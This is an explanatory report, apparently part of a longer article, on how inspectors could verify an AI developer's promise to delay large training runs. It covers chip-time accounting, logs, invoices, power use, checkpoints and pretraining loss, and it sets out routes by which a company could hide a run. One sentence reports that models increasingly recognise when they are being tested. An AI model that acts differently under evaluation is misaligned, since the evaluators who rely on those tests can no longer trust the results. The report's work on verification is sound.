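The inspector could start by counting the company's chips, comparing purchase records with the machines in a random sample of its buildings. The software that assigns jobs to chips in large computing clusters can record who started each job, which chips it used and how long it ran. The inspector could then add up the jobs to see how much of the available chip time the company can explain. Some tools for this already exist. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which tracks and stops AI workloads, according to the company's *Safety* news page.

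Scher suggests that companies keep records of their computing jobs, code changes and meetings, and show inspectors any they request. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. A cryptographically signed log would let inspectors detect later changes, but it would not stop an employee from labelling a forbidden job as something innocent.

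The inspector therefore also needs records that the company didn't write. A cloud provider's invoices show how much computing a developer rented, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for such providers to keep records and verify what their customers do. Electricity bills give another check. The power meter described earlier can often detect training within a day. But Anthropic's delay still allows some kinds of training, so a suspicious reading would help the inspector decide which job to ask about but would not prove a breach.

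#### Saved models

Developers save copies of a model during a long training run so they can restart after a fault. An inspector could compare these copies with the job records and ask about any that did not match.

Evaluators could also measure the saved models' pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a much lower loss than any the company had declared would suggest undeclared pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures and proposed common limits based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

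*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. An embedded evaluator could limit this disclosure by checking the figures in private. But OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so developers would need a shared test set to compare results fairly.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Testing capability directly could reveal such gains, but Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given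 amount of training should improve a model. He would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate further.

#### Staff

Inspectors could interview engineers separately and ask what a particular cluster was used for the week before. A company could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that it was keeping its promise. Scher thinks these statements would be cheap but useless against a highly competent cheat. Their main value may be that an employee's refusal to sign would warn the inspector.

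Scher expects whistleblowers, along with intelligence agencies, to be the best way to find secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A voluntary scheme might collect no penalties, so its members would have to fund the rewards in advance.

The engineers at Peach Bottom complained to the company's management before they went to the NRC. During a six-week pause, employees of an AI developer would need a quicker route, such as a confidential line straight to the inspectors. Even that would fail if the company told only a few loyal people about the training run.

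### An example: 40,000 chips that nobody can explain

Suppose a developer owns 500,000 chips and promises to start no large training run for six weeks. Its records account for 92% of the chips' time. The missing 8% is equivalent to 40,000 chips running for the whole 1,008 hours. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a million billion), the missing time could hold:

**40,000 chips × 1,008 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations = about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations**

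The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. A training run hidden in the unexplained time could therefore be 15 times the European threshold and larger than the American one.

A developer that explained 92% of its chip time might look very open and still have enough left to train a frontier model it had promised not to start. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had taken far fewer, 机器之心 reported. Those included models that advanced the frontier.

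| Chip time unexplained | What it could hold in six weeks | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | About 15 times as much |
| 1% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations | Nearly twice as much |
| 0.5% | 9 × 10²⁴ operations | Slightly less |

To rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the inspector would have to account for about 94.5% of the chip time. Ruling out a run of 10²⁵ operations would require about 99.5%. These figures depend on how efficiently the chips run. If the chips ran at only 40% of the assumed speed, the unaccounted-for 8% of chip time would still be enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold.

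Missing chip time does not prove that anyone cheated, because chips break down, sit idle between jobs and run tests that nobody labels properly. The pattern of the gaps matters as much as their total. A large run normally needs thousands of connected chips working together for days or weeks. If the missing 8% is made up of ten-minute gaps scattered across 20 sites, it would be very hard to use for one big run. But if most of it comes from a single 40,000-chip building, the inspector should go there and check its electricity use.

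Before the pause starts, developers could agree on how much unexplained time is acceptable and what happens if a company exceeds it. If they wait until an inspector reports 8% unexplained time, each company will argue for whatever limit suits it.

### Periodic visits or continuous presence?

In the example, a hidden run on 40,000 chips would pass the European threshold in just under three days and reach 10²⁶ operations after 29 days. Inspectors who came every two years, as nuclear inspectors do, would almost certainly miss the run while it was happening. One surprise visit at a random time each quarter would have only about a 46% chance of falling during a particular six-week run, and the inspectors would also have to choose the right building.

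Visiting inspectors can check past records, so they might still discover a run that ended before they arrived. But the company would have had weeks to conceal the evidence, and it might already have the model. According to the deterrence formula discussed earlier, catching the run early is a stronger deterrent, because the developer then loses what it hoped to gain.

Inspectors stationed permanently on site can check new computing jobs every day and ask about an unexplained rise in power use while the engineers still remember it. The NRC has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI developers. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come close to this. They can observe models during training and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had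 yet set standards for what such evaluators should be able to see.

Keeping inspectors on site continuously isn't enough either. The NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse knew about the acid on the reactor lid and trusted the company to deal with it. A second team that arrives without warning and repeats some of the resident inspectors' checks, as in the Gujarat trial, would help guard against this.

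The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. AI companies might be just as reluctant to accuse one another, so choosing the sites and dates by lottery would be better than relying on companies to request inspections.

### What a count of chips would miss

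#### Small experiments

A developer can keep a promise not to pretrain a large model and still learn how to train a better one. Scher cites research on the technical improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. The missing chip time in the example would be enough for about 145,000 projects of that size. Even if the inspector accounted for 99.9% of the developer's chip time, the rest would be equivalent to 500 chips, which could run about 60 such projects at once.

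Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small groups of chips. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. He suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for new methods that might have come from forbidden research. This would help only if the agreement restricted research as well as training, and Anthropic's delay does not restrict research.

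#### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, a developer can get a stronger model from the same number of operations, so a limit on operations that rules out a dangerous model in January might allow one by December. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that more efficient use of computing accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, so he considers loss a better basis for a limit than computing power alone.

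Developers can also get around a limit on training, and Ansari describes research that found four ways to do so. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model they already have, or let a finished model do more work on each question. The last method uses extra computing after training, when the model is in use, so an inspector could easily mistake it for ordinary service to customers.

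#### Rented chips

A developer could rent chips through a subsidiary or contractor the inspector doesn't know about. The cloud provider would have an invoice but might not know who was behind the order. Inspectors would need several providers to search their records for large, unexplained customers. Some of those providers compete with the developer under inspection. Google, for example, both rents out computing power and trains frontier models. It should send such records to the neutral inspector without showing them to its own AI researchers.

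### Why a kept promise may change little

An inspector might confirm that Anthropic kept its promise in full and still find that the delay made little difference to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much each of Anthropic's steps would slow the arrival of more dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days for the six-week delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

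Research continues while pretraining is delayed. When the run starts, it can use whatever Anthropic has learned in the meantime, so the company may recover most of the lost time. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a rival might value a chance to catch up by six weeks even if dangerous AI were delayed by only two or three days.

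The 14-day wait could do more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

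Even the 60-day wait in the paper's title would gain only about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. All these forecasts come from one group's model and have wide margins of error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The promise that is easier to inspect therefore seems to achieve less. Inspectors could more easily detect a large pretraining run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, than a breach of the 14-day wait, which could be one researcher asking a new model for help with an experiment.

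Lifland's group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The cap would restrict small experiments as well as large training runs, and inspectors could check it with much the same chip accounting. They would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, but would not have to decide whether each experiment was meant to make models safer or more capable.
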